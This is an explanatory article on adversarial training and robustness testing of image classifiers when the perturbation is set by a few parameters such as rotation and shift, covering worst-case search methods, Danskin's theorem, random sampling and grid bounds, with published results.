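# Finding the worst case over a few perturbation parameters in adversarial training and testing

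## Worst-case training when the perturbation is a few parameters

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model for damaging changes to its inputs. For each example, it searches within fixed limits for the change that increases the model's error most, then trains the model on the changed example instead of the original. Much of the research concerns image classifiers and pixel noise, which is a separate small change to every pixel. But often a few numbers determine the whole change, such as the angle of a tilted photograph, the position of a camera, or the speed of another car in a driving simulation. Even with so few numbers to search, the usual method, which follows the slope of the model's error uphill, often stops well short of the worst case. The model then appears more robust than it is, both in training and in later tests.

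### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a minimization with a maximization inside it. With the transformation written out, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(T(x;\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The perturbation parameters δ are the few numbers or choices that fix a transformation, and T(x;δ) is the transformed input. The model f has weights θ, and the loss L measures how bad its answer is. For classifiers, L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The perturbation set Δ contains every parameter value that an attacker may use. E averages the worst-case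 loss over the data distribution D, and training adjusts the weights to minimize this average.

The maximum over δ is inside the minimum over the weights. This order matters because the attacker knows the weights and chooses δ after they are set, as Mądry and Kolter explain in the chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* of their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*. If the weights bring the whole expression close to zero, the model resists the perturbations in Δ, whatever method is used to find them. This guarantee depends on the computed maximum being the true one.

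Worst-case search is useful even when there is no real attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, while a deliberate search may find it. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) applies the min-max idea to changes in lighting and weather, and lists better algorithms for solving the min-max problem among the open problems.

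### One picture, turned and shifted

The standard small example comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. The attacker may turn a picture by an angle φ around its centre and then shift it by (u, v) pixels, so δ = (φ, u, v). A pixel at position (a, b), counted from the centre, moves to

$$a' = a\cos\varphi - b\sin\varphi + u,\qquad b' = a\sin\varphi + b\cos\varphi + v$$

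For a picture of a dog, 32 pixels on each side, Δ might allow up to 30° of rotation either way and up to 3 pixels of shift in each direction. With φ = 30°, u = 3 and v = 0, the pixel ten places to the right of the centre moves to about (11.66, 5). No pixel sits at 11.66, so the software blends neighbouring values (bilinear interpolation), which also lets it calculate how the loss responds to a slight change in φ, u or v.

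The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the (φ, u, v) that gives the highest loss on the dog image. The search algorithm is called the inner solver, and each evaluation of the model at a chosen δ is a query. The outer minimization then holds the rotated and shifted image fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on it. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions that contain a maximum, justifies this alternation when the solver has found the exact maximum. The worst angle for the dog may change with each weight update, so the search starts over each time the image is used again.

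Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shifts stay at zero and the loss on the dog has a peak of 0.6 at φ = 8° and another of 3.1 at φ = −23°. At a loss of 0.6, the model gives "dog" a probability of about 0.55, which is enough for the right answer. At 3.1, the probability is below 0.05. A solver that starts at 5° and only climbs will stop at 8°. The optimality gap is the true highest loss over Δ minus the highest loss the solver found. Here it is 2.5, if no point in Δ has a loss above 3.1.

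### Why a few parameters can be harder than thousands

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Any local maximum of a concave function is therefore also its global maximum. The dog's loss is non-concave because it dips between its two peaks. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, notes that the inner maximization is non-concave for most modern classes of model. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes finding the exact maximum for pixel noise as NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody expects a fast algorithm that solves every case.

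The loss is also non-concave for pixel noise, but gradient ascent usually works well there. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the usual Δ lets each change by at most a small amount ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss despite its name, moves every number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any number that has passed its limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found peaks that were far apart but similar in height, so it hardly matters which one the solver climbs. They did not rule out isolated peaks that are much higher, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) still treat plain PGD as a strong baseline on pixel noise, usually close in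 strength to combinations of attacks that take more computation.

For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues describe a different loss landscape, with many low local maxima and, on some data, large flat regions where the gradient is close to zero. Part of the explanation is probably the number of directions available, though this is a heuristic, not a theorem. Gradient ascent gets stuck only where every direction leads down or stays level. Among 3,072 directions there is often one that still leads up, but among three there may well be none. Distance also matters, because pixel noise stays within a tiny ball around the original picture, whereas a rotation of a few degrees, which a person barely notices, can change a great many pixel values by a lot. A search that moves from 8° to −23° therefore passes through a long series of quite different inputs.

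An advantage of having only a few parameters is that one can try every combination of values, or nearly every one. Engstrom and colleagues use a grid with 31 angles and 5 values for each of the two shifts, which makes 775 settings per image. A grid over pixel noise with only two values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers would have 2^3,072 points, a count with 925 digits.

Not every parameter has a gradient to follow. An angle is continuous, so it can take any value between 8° and 9°, and the loss at 8.5° is usually close to the loss at either end. The order in which a program applies three filters, such as blur, sharpen and contrast, is discrete, with six possible orders and nothing between them. JPEG quality, which controls how coarsely compression rounds the image data, seems continuous but is in effect non-differentiable, because a slight change either leaves a rounded value the same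 or makes it jump.

The system under test can also make the loss jump. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) studies a camera system for landing aircraft whose perturbation parameters, camera roll and image contrast, are both continuous. A network marks the corners of the runway, a selection step keeps only the detection with the highest confidence, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from the corners. The loss is the error in that position, and it can jump when a different detection becomes the most confident. The usual solver also provides no gradients, so the gradient attack needs a differentiable substitute. The stated safety requirement fails when the position error exceeds 1,000 metres.

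### Robust accuracy, and the direction of the error

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every δ in Δ. Accuracy under an attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after one particular solver has searched for a δ that causes an error. The solver may miss such a δ, so accuracy under an attack is never lower than robust accuracy, which is why Doldo and colleagues call such figures upper bounds. Grid accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly at every point of a stated finite grid, is also an upper bound, since the model may fail between the points.

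Ordinary test error measured on a sample of pictures may be too high or too low, but these errors average out. With worst-case loss, the error has a fixed direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write that the measured risk is "biased downwards" from the true risk. They call the difference, which is the optimality gap averaged over the data, the model's obscurity to the attack.

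In testing, a solver that stops at 8° finds the dog correctly classified and counts it as safe, so the reported robust accuracy is too high. In training, the same solver supplies the dog at 8°, so the update improves the weights for that angle but does not address −23°. Training therefore minimizes a loss that is lower than the true worst case. Using one weak solver for both training and testing is even worse, because training then removes exactly the failures that the test can find.

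Running several attacks helps if their results are combined correctly. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each input across all attacks before averaging over the inputs. If ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the inputs, accuracy is 90% under each attack alone but zero when the results are combined this way. Even the combined accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

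A large search budget does not remove every error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points to a perturbation set that is too small, and to the surrogate loss that solvers maximize instead of the number of mistakes. For example, with three possible labels, a model may give the correct one a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each, so its prediction is right with a cross-entropy of 1.08. At another δ it may give the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, so its prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A perfect maximizer of the loss would return the first δ, where the model is right, so a careful tester also checks for a mistake at every δ queried.

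### The solvers

- Grid search queries the model at every point of a finite grid over Δ and keeps the worst.
- Worst-of-k draws k random parameter settings and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- A first-order attack, usually PGD, performs gradient ascent on δ through a differentiable transformation.
- Global optimization divides Δ into regions and spends its queries on those that could still contain the highest loss, given some Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the loss can change as the parameters change.
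- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far and queries next where that model predicts a high loss or is very uncertain.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of parameter settings, discards the harmless ones and draws new ones near the most damaging.
- A learned attacker is a network or policy that proposes damaging parameters at once, after training of its own, in place of a fresh search for each input.

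Some methods combine features of these approaches. Uesato and colleagues estimate a slope from the difference between pairs of queries, which gives a hill-climbing search a direction even where no gradient exists. Theau and Ducoffe use DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles"), a global method that needs no Lipschitz constant in advance because it considers all possible values of the constant at once. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses a learned attacker that predicts the parameters of a colour change and a warp from an image's features, without an inner search loop.

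A certification method computes an upper bound on the true maximum loss, whereas the highest loss a solver finds is a lower bound. If the upper bound is low enough, it provides a certificate, a proof that no δ in Δ changes the model's answer on that input (some methods allow a small stated probability of error).

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can quantify the effect of a given optimality gap, but only under assumptions that real networks may not meet. When Δ is finite, as with six filter orders, exhaustive enumeration finds the exact worst case. For an angle, it finds the exact worst case on the grid, but a worse one may lie between grid points. Certificates cover the angles between grid points too, but Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a loose certificate can fail on a robust model, much as a failed attack may mean either that the model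 is robust or that the attack missed a perturbation.

Comparing attacks on the same model with the same number of queries shows which solver finds the highest loss. Judging how far that loss is from the true maximum also requires enumeration or an upper bound. Training experiments show whether a better inner solver produces a better model, but their results are only as reliable as the attack used to evaluate the finished models. That attack should be stronger than any used in training.

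A re-evaluation, in which a later team attacks a published model again, needs only one damaging δ to refute a claim of robustness on that input, but it proves much less if it finds none. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check for this case. The tester alters the model so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then runs the same attack again. If the attack misses those too, its earlier failure provides little evidence about the original model's robustness.

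Simulation tests apply the same logic to whole systems, such as a self-driving car. This search, called falsification, looks for scenario parameters under which the simulated system breaks a stated safety requirement. Each query is a full simulation run. A violation proves that the simulated system can break the requirement. Whether the real car would fail in the same way depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, which further searching in the simulator can't establish.

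## What theory guarantees when the worst case is only approximated

Each update in adversarial training uses the loss at a single δ, the worst one the solver found in Δ. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which one point is enough, but it assumes an exact maximum, and most solvers only approximate it. How much protection remains depends on whether the solver's errors are small everywhere or concentrated in a part of Δ it never reaches.

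### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and F(θ) for its maximum over Δ. Mądry and colleagues set out the theorem in an appendix, with three conditions. Δ must be compact, which for ranges of numbers means that they are bounded and include their endpoints. The loss must be differentiable in the weights for every δ. The gradient with respect to the weights must also change continuously as θ and δ vary. F then has a slope in every direction h in which the weights might move:

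$$F'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)} h^{\top}\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

Here Δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that maximize the loss at θ. If there is only one, δ*, then the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with respect to θ, with the perturbation held fixed at δ*: ∇F(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

For the dog picture, whose loss has peaks of 3.1 at −23° and 0.6 at 8°, the update can therefore use the loss at −23° alone. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst angle slightly, but the loss is flat at the top of a peak, so this shift hardly affects the maximum. The peak at 8° is too low to matter until the weights have changed a lot.

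The theorem needs no derivative with respect to δ, and every finite set is compact, so it covers the six filter orders as well as an angle. A loss that jumps as a continuous parameter changes, as in the aircraft landing system, can break the continuity condition and may have no maximum, only values that approach a limit without reaching it. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the set of choices may also not be compact if the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations.

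Most image networks also violate the differentiability condition, because their ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for such losses that uses sets of generalized gradients instead of single gradients.

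### When two peaks are equally high

Suppose a model has one weight θ, constrained to lie between −1 and 1, and the loss has exactly two peaks over Δ. Peak A has loss 2 − θ and peak B has loss 1.99 + θ. The worst-case loss is the higher of the two. As a function of θ, it is V-shaped, with its minimum of 1.995 at θ = 0.005, where the two peaks are equal.

At that point both peaks are maximizers. The gradient at A is −1, so a step against it raises θ, and the loss at B rises above 1.995. A step against the gradient at B lowers θ, and the loss at A rises. Either way the worst-case loss increases, however short the step.

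This does no harm if training stops there, since θ = 0.005 is already the best value. With two weights, the same thing can happen while improvement is still possible. If the peaks are tied, with gradient (−3, 1) at A and (1, 1) at B, a step against A's gradient moves the weights in the direction (3, −1), which lowers A but raises B. A step in the direction (0, −1) would lower both.

Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, used a counterexample of this kind against a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from the theorem. The corollary states that the worst-case loss falls in the direction opposite the gradient at any maximizer, unless that gradient is zero. To prove it, Mądry and colleagues showed that the loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. This holds on a smooth slope, but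 at the bottom of a V the loss rises in both directions.

A safe direction has to account for every tied maximizer. One way to find it is to take all weighted averages of the gradients at those maximizers (the convex hull) and pick the shortest vector among them. If that vector isn't zero, a short enough step against it lowers all the tied peaks. In the two-weight example, the vector is (0, 1). In the one-weight example, the averages of −1 and +1 include zero, so no direction lowers both peaks. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this reading of the theorem and called it Danskin's Descent Direction.

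Minimizing a maximum tends to produce exact ties, because training lowers the highest peak until another is just as high. Near-ties cause trouble too. At θ = 0, A is the only maximizer, with a loss of 2, but any step longer than 0.01 raises B's loss above 2.

When the loss is convex in the weights, the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of F, the slope of a straight line that touches F and never rises above it. Descent along subgradients converges with suitable step sizes, even if an occasional step is bad, and *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) relies on this. The steps must be modest, though. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which attacker and model take turns giving their best response, and proves that it may never settle, even for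 a linear classifier. In the example with two peaks, the best response to A is θ = 1, which puts B at 2.99. The best response to B is θ = −1, which puts A at 3, and the cycle repeats forever.

It is less clear how much ties matter for real networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Latorre and colleagues found that their method gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training, using networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network). PGD training did better with ReLUs and batch normalization, which they say current theory cannot explain.

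A later test on text classifiers gave less favorable results. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied the method to film reviews, and the model appeared to keep an accuracy of 56.5% under one word-substitution attack. But training had made the model's confidence scores so extreme that they gave the attack little information to guide its search. When the researchers rescaled the scores, repeated the search, and tried the resulting texts on the model without rescaling, accuracy fell to 18.4%, compared with 18.8% for a model with no adversarial training. Nearly all of the apparent gain was due to the failure of the first search.

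### When the solver misses the highest peak

Suppose the solver returns a point δ̂ whose loss is within ε of the maximum, so its optimality gap is at most ε. If the loss is convex in the weights, then for any other weights θ′

$$F(\theta')\;\ge\; g(\theta',\hat\delta)\;\ge\; g(\theta,\hat\delta)+\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)\;\ge\; F(\theta)-\varepsilon+\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)$$

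The left-hand inequality holds because a maximum is at least as high as the loss at any one point, and the middle one is convexity. The gradient at δ̂ therefore serves as a subgradient with an error of at most ε. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, adapt a standard convergence result that follows from this. After H steps of a suitable fixed size, the average θ̄ of the weights visited satisfies

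$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{G\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert}{\sqrt H}+\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\varepsilon_t$$

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the best choice of weights, G a bound on the size of the gradients, and ε_t the solver's gap at step t. The gaps average out and do not compound. With G = 1, a starting distance of 1, 10,000 steps and an average gap of 0.01, training ends within 0.02 of the best possible worst-case loss. Deep networks are not convex in their weights. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect something similar near a local minimum, but they do not prove it.

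The two peaks show what this bound does and doesn't guarantee. A solver that always comes within 0.01 of the maximum can return the lower peak only while θ is between 0 and 0.01, because the peaks differ in height by |0.01 − 2θ|. Outside that interval it returns the higher peak, and the update pushes θ back. With short steps, θ stays in or close to the interval, where the true worst loss is at most 2.00, which is 0.005 above the optimum.

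If a solver never finds A, it returns B every time, so every update lowers θ. At θ = −1, it computes a loss of 0.99, while the true worst loss, at A, is 3.

At θ = 0.005, where the peaks are level, this solver had an optimality gap of zero, so a comparison on that model would have rated it at least as good as the other solver. The gap grew to 2.01 because training lowered the loss only where the solver searched. The convergence bound still holds because it includes the gap at every set of weights that training visits. But a tester who measures the gap once, on a fixed model, learns little about the gap after training.

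A blind spot, a region that the solver always misses, does far more damage than random misses or a small error everywhere. If a solver randomly misses A in one search out of three, then whenever A is the higher peak, the updates still raise θ by a third of a step on average. This is one reason a few random draws can be enough in training.

Mądry and colleagues justify using local maxima by shrinking Δ to a region where the peak PGD found is the highest. Danskin's theorem then guarantees progress against an attacker who must stay in that region. This guarantee holds even for the solver that never finds A, because training makes perfect progress around B. For pixel noise, the assumption did little visible harm, since the peaks they found were similar in height. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly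 apply when PGD does the search, but reports good robustness in practice, at least to the kind of noise used in training.

A solver that misses the worst case can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with loss max(θx, 0)², where the attacker picks x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the loss is largest at x = 1, where its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so a training step would reduce θ. But the slope in x is zero at x = 0, so gradient ascent that starts there stays there. The gradient with respect to θ is zero there too, so θ never changes.

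### A penalty that leaves only one peak

Sinha, Namkoong and co-authors proposed in 2018 to change the inner problem until it has a single peak. As Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the method, the attacker may move an example ẑ to any point z but pays for the distance, and so maximizes

$$g(\theta,z)-\lambda\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$$

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to z has Lipschitz constant M. The loss then curves upward by at most M, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of 2λ, so the penalized loss is strongly concave when λ > M/2. It therefore has a single maximizer, which gradient ascent finds, and Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient for training.

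This makes the attacker much weaker. Suppose the dog's loss varies with the angle like a cosine wave, with neighboring peaks at −23° and 8°, which are 31° apart. At the maximizer, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so any λ above M/2 keeps the attacker within 31°/2π, or about 4.9°, of the original angle. Starting from 0°, the attacker can't reach either peak.

For a real network, M is also very hard to bound. Even the ordinary Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds on the order of a million for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. A penalty based on such a large bound keeps every example almost in place, so adversarial training effectively becomes ordinary training.

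They therefore use smaller penalties, accept that the problem has several peaks, and look for better solvers. Climbing separately from each example can move the examples farther than necessary. In a two-dimensional illustration, ascent moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). If the two examples swap endpoints, the total loss stays the same, but the total squared distance falls from about 36.6 to 28.0. The average saving from the best such reassignment, times λ, is a lower bound on the solver's average gap from the true maximum, and a tester can compute it without knowing that maximum. A saving of zero does not show that the gap is small, because a solver that never moves anything also has zero saving, as does plain ascent with small steps when each example is a single number.

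Their multi-start solver lets each example adopt the best endpoint found for any example in its batch, then climbs again. They also train a learned attacker whose structure (the gradient of a convex function) rules out wasteful swaps. On CIFAR-10 with pixel noise, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of several attacks:

| Inner solver used in training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
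|---|---|---|
| PGD within a fixed distance | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Plain ascent with a penalty | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
| Multi-start ascent with a penalty | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Learned attacker, unrestricted | 44.3% | 11,051 s |
| Learned attacker, gradient of a convex function | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

Multi-start ascent gained 5.6 points over plain ascent but took 2.7 times as long. The comparison does not include plain ascent with independent restarts and the same total time, so part of the gain may come from more searching. Wasted distance also does not explain the whole ranking, because one of the sampling methods wasted more distance than any other solver, yet its model came third under AutoAttack.

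In another of the study's tasks, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, and only the pole's mass and length vary. Training against the learned attacker with the convex structure gave the longest balancing times on every variant tested, and multi-start ascent came second. The harder variants lay outside the training range, so the results show how well the controllers generalize to new conditions, not how close any solver came to the worst case inside the range. A fine grid over the two parameters could have measured how close each solver came.

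### What random draws can find

Worst-of-k needs no gradient and no concavity, and its chance of success follows from one quantity. Let p be the fraction of Δ in which the model gives a wrong answer on a particular input. One uniform draw misses that region with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

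$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 5%, ten draws have a 40% chance of at least one success, and 59 draws have a 95% chance. With p = 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 draws. For small p, it requires about 3/p draws.

Small failing regions can make a model look much more robust than it is. If a model fails on 1% of Δ for three images in ten and never fails on the others, its robust accuracy is 70%. Worst-of-10 exposes each vulnerable image with a probability of only 9.6%, so the measured accuracy averages about 97%.

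The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but it often affects p. If failure requires each parameter to fall within a particular tenth of its range, p is 10% with one parameter and 0.1% with three. The number of draws needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure then rises from 29 to 2,995.

The same reasoning shows what worst-of-k measures when the loss varies continuously. The highest of k draws leaves, on average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of Δ where the loss is higher still. For ten draws that is about 9%. If Q(q) is the loss that a fraction q of Δ does not exceed, the expected result of worst-of-k is

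$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,k\,q^{k-1}\,dq$$

This is an average of the quantiles, with most of the weight near the top, so worst-of-k targets an upper quantile of the loss rather than its maximum. For example, if the loss is 3.1 on 1% of Δ and 0.1 everywhere else, worst-of-10 returns 0.39 on average.

### What a grid can rule out

A grid can bound the true maximum if the loss has a known Lipschitz constant K. Take one parameter, with grid points a distance s apart and one at each end of the range. No value lies more than s/2 from a grid point, and over that distance the loss can rise by at most Ks/2. Hence

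$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} g \;\le\; \max_{\text{grid}} g+\frac{Ks}{2}$$

Suppose the loss on the dog changes by at most 0.5 per degree. On a grid from −30° to 30° in steps of 2°, the true maximum can exceed the grid maximum by at most 0.5. If the highest loss on the grid is 0.15, the loss is at most 0.65 at every angle in this range. A cross-entropy below 0.693 means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so these 31 queries are enough to certify that the dog is classified correctly at every rotation in the range.

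With several parameters, the bound includes an allowance for each one. The grid of 775 settings that Engstrom and colleagues use has steps of 2° for rotation and 1.5 pixels for shifts of up to 3 pixels either way. The true worst case is therefore at most the grid maximum plus 1° times the constant for rotation, plus 0.75 pixels times the constant for each shift. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 31 values per parameter, three parameters require 29,791 points and six require about 888 million. Halving every step multiplies the number of points by about eight for three parameters and 64 for six. Global methods such as DIRECT place points unevenly with the aim of using fewer queries.

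The bound depends on K, the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the perturbation parameters. For a network, a value of K that can be proved may be so large that the bound is useless, while a value estimated from sampled slopes may be too low, so the bound may not hold. If the loss jumps as the parameters change, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

A Lipschitz constant also helps random sampling, because it prevents peaks from being arbitrarily narrow. If the dog's loss at its worst angle is 1 above the level at which the model starts to fail, and K is 0.5 per degree, the failing region extends at least 2° on either side. That is 4° out of 60°, or 6.7% of Δ, and 44 draws have a 95% chance of finding it. With three parameters and the same proportions in each, changing all three at once can lower the loss three times as fast. The region that must fail is then an octahedron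 around the worst point, with one sixth of the volume of its enclosing box. It covers only about 0.005% of Δ, so the same chance of finding it requires about 60,700 draws. The number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters unless the failing region is larger than this minimum.

### Whether the maximum is the right target

All these results are about finding the highest loss. One objection is that a tiny failing region should not determine how a model is trained. A chapter of Robey's 2024 thesis covers probabilistic robustness, a standard between average and worst-case performance. It requires the loss on an input to stay below a given level for all but a small fraction ρ of the perturbations, under a stated probability distribution over Δ. Training then minimizes a high quantile of the loss, which is close to what worst-of-k estimates.

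Random draws can test this standard. If 299 uniform draws on an input produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than 1% of Δ for that input, however many parameters there are. But no number of draws can bound the maximum loss without some limit on how fast the loss can change. Training for a looser target may also reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs by less. In Robey's experiments with two sizes of image network, settings that increased robustness to pixel noise lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures.

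Another chapter still targets the worst case but searches for it differently. It treats training as a semi-infinite problem, one with finitely many weights but a separate constraint for every δ in Δ. The algorithm, DALE, uses Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The samples favour regions of high loss but need not all end at the same peak. Robey reports that on CIFAR-10 DALE improved on the best earlier results both with and without pixel noise.

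Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker should maximize the margin by which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's, rather than the loss that training minimizes. A positive margin always means the model has made a mistake, which is not true of a high cross-entropy.

The case for keeping the maximum is strong in safety-critical uses. Suppose an aircraft landing system fails on 0.1% of the combinations of camera roll and contrast. It easily meets a standard that allows failure on 1% of them, and 299 random draws would miss the fault about three times in four. Yet if every combination were equally likely, 100,000 landings would produce about 100 failures. An attacker would choose the failing combinations, however rare they are. Real conditions also seldom match the test distribution. For example,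 low sun at one airport could put many of its evening landings inside that 0.1%.

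## Exhaustive grid search and the worst cases between grid points

For rotations and shifts, the closest most experiments come to finding the true worst case is trying every point on a fairly fine grid. Researchers use the result to judge solvers that need less compute. How reliable this standard is depends on how much worse the cases between grid points can be.

### What 775 settings per picture found

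Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels on each side), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories, here 299 pixels on each side). Their 31 × 5 × 5 grid covered rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's width, which meant 3 pixels for the small pictures and 24 for ImageNet. These are their 2019 results for networks with standard training:

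| Share of pictures classified correctly | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| At one random setting | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| At every shift on the grid, without rotation | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| At every angle on the grid, without shift | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| At all 775 settings | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, testing one random combination of rotation and shift per picture lowers accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 73 for the full grid. Testing rotations and shifts separately also misses many errors. Shifts alone cause errors on 10.2% of the digits and rotations alone on 29.0%, so at most 39.2% fail under one kind of change. The full grid causes errors on 74.0%, so at least a third of all the digits fail only when a rotation and a shift occur together.

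Adversarial training against pixel noise did not help. A network trained that way had a grid accuracy of 1.20% on MNIST, lower than the standard network's, and another had 6.02% on CIFAR-10.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml ran the same grid on other networks in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), with similar results. Standard training gave a grid accuracy of 9.52% on CIFAR-10, 18.85% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 5.09% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They also tested a network whose filters have quarter turns and reflections built in. It classified 93.39% of unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but its grid accuracy was 16.85%.

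Cropping can't be the main cause of the low grid accuracy. Turning or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with enough black border to keep all of it in view, then trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Grid accuracy was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet result was lower than without the border.

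Grid accuracy also depends on how the software fills the empty corners. In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures with black corners had a grid accuracy of 59.87%. When the test used the same angles and shifts but filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture, grid accuracy fell to 40.55%. An exhaustive search over δ therefore covers only one version of the transformation T, and a tester who wants to cover both kinds of corner has to add that choice to Δ.

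### What the grid shows about the loss

A grid also maps the loss, which a single attack does not. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy of randomly chosen pictures against the angle and the sideways shift, and found the low peaks and flat regions. The flat regions appeared on MNIST, which had fewer peaks. The networks in that study date from 2019 or earlier, but Theau and Ducoffe found in 2026 that gradient search often did worse than random sampling on their runway system, and they also attribute this to a non-convex loss.

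The angles at which a network fails form separate intervals, with correct answers between them. The researchers found this by testing 50 random ImageNet pictures on a grid of rotations alone and marking every failing angle. Testing only the extreme angles can therefore miss failures, and a tester who finds one failing angle cannot assume that the network fails at every larger one.

The worst case is easier to find for some parameters. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, examined how a network's answer changed as they smoothed a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels. In their example, the answer nearly always changed once the averaging window passed a certain size. When they varied brightness instead, the answer changed with no obvious pattern. A few queries at the strong end of the range would therefore find most of the failures for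 smoothing, but there seems to be no such shortcut for brightness and rotation.

Pictures also differ in how many grid settings cause misclassification. Most of the pictures Engstrom and colleagues tested failed at only a few settings, but a considerable minority failed at 20% or more, including about one in ten correctly classified MNIST digits. Ten random draws expose such a picture at least 89% of the time. If a picture fails at only one of the 775 settings, ten draws from the grid expose it 1.3% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 2,300 draws, three times as many queries as trying every setting once. Random sampling is therefore an efficient way to find the most vulnerable pictures, but not those with a single failing setting.

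### What a finer grid finds

Yang and colleagues checked whether 775 settings were enough by retesting some of their networks with 7,500, using 75 angles and 10 values for each shift. All of these networks were trained on worst-of-10 examples. Some were also trained on unchanged pictures, and one group was penalized for giving different outputs for a picture and its transformed version. Each figure is a mean over several training runs, with a standard error of less than half a point.

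| Training, and the change in grid accuracy from 775 to 7,500 settings | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 and unchanged pictures | 88.83% → 88.02% | 68.14% → 65.69% | 35.93% → 33.62% |
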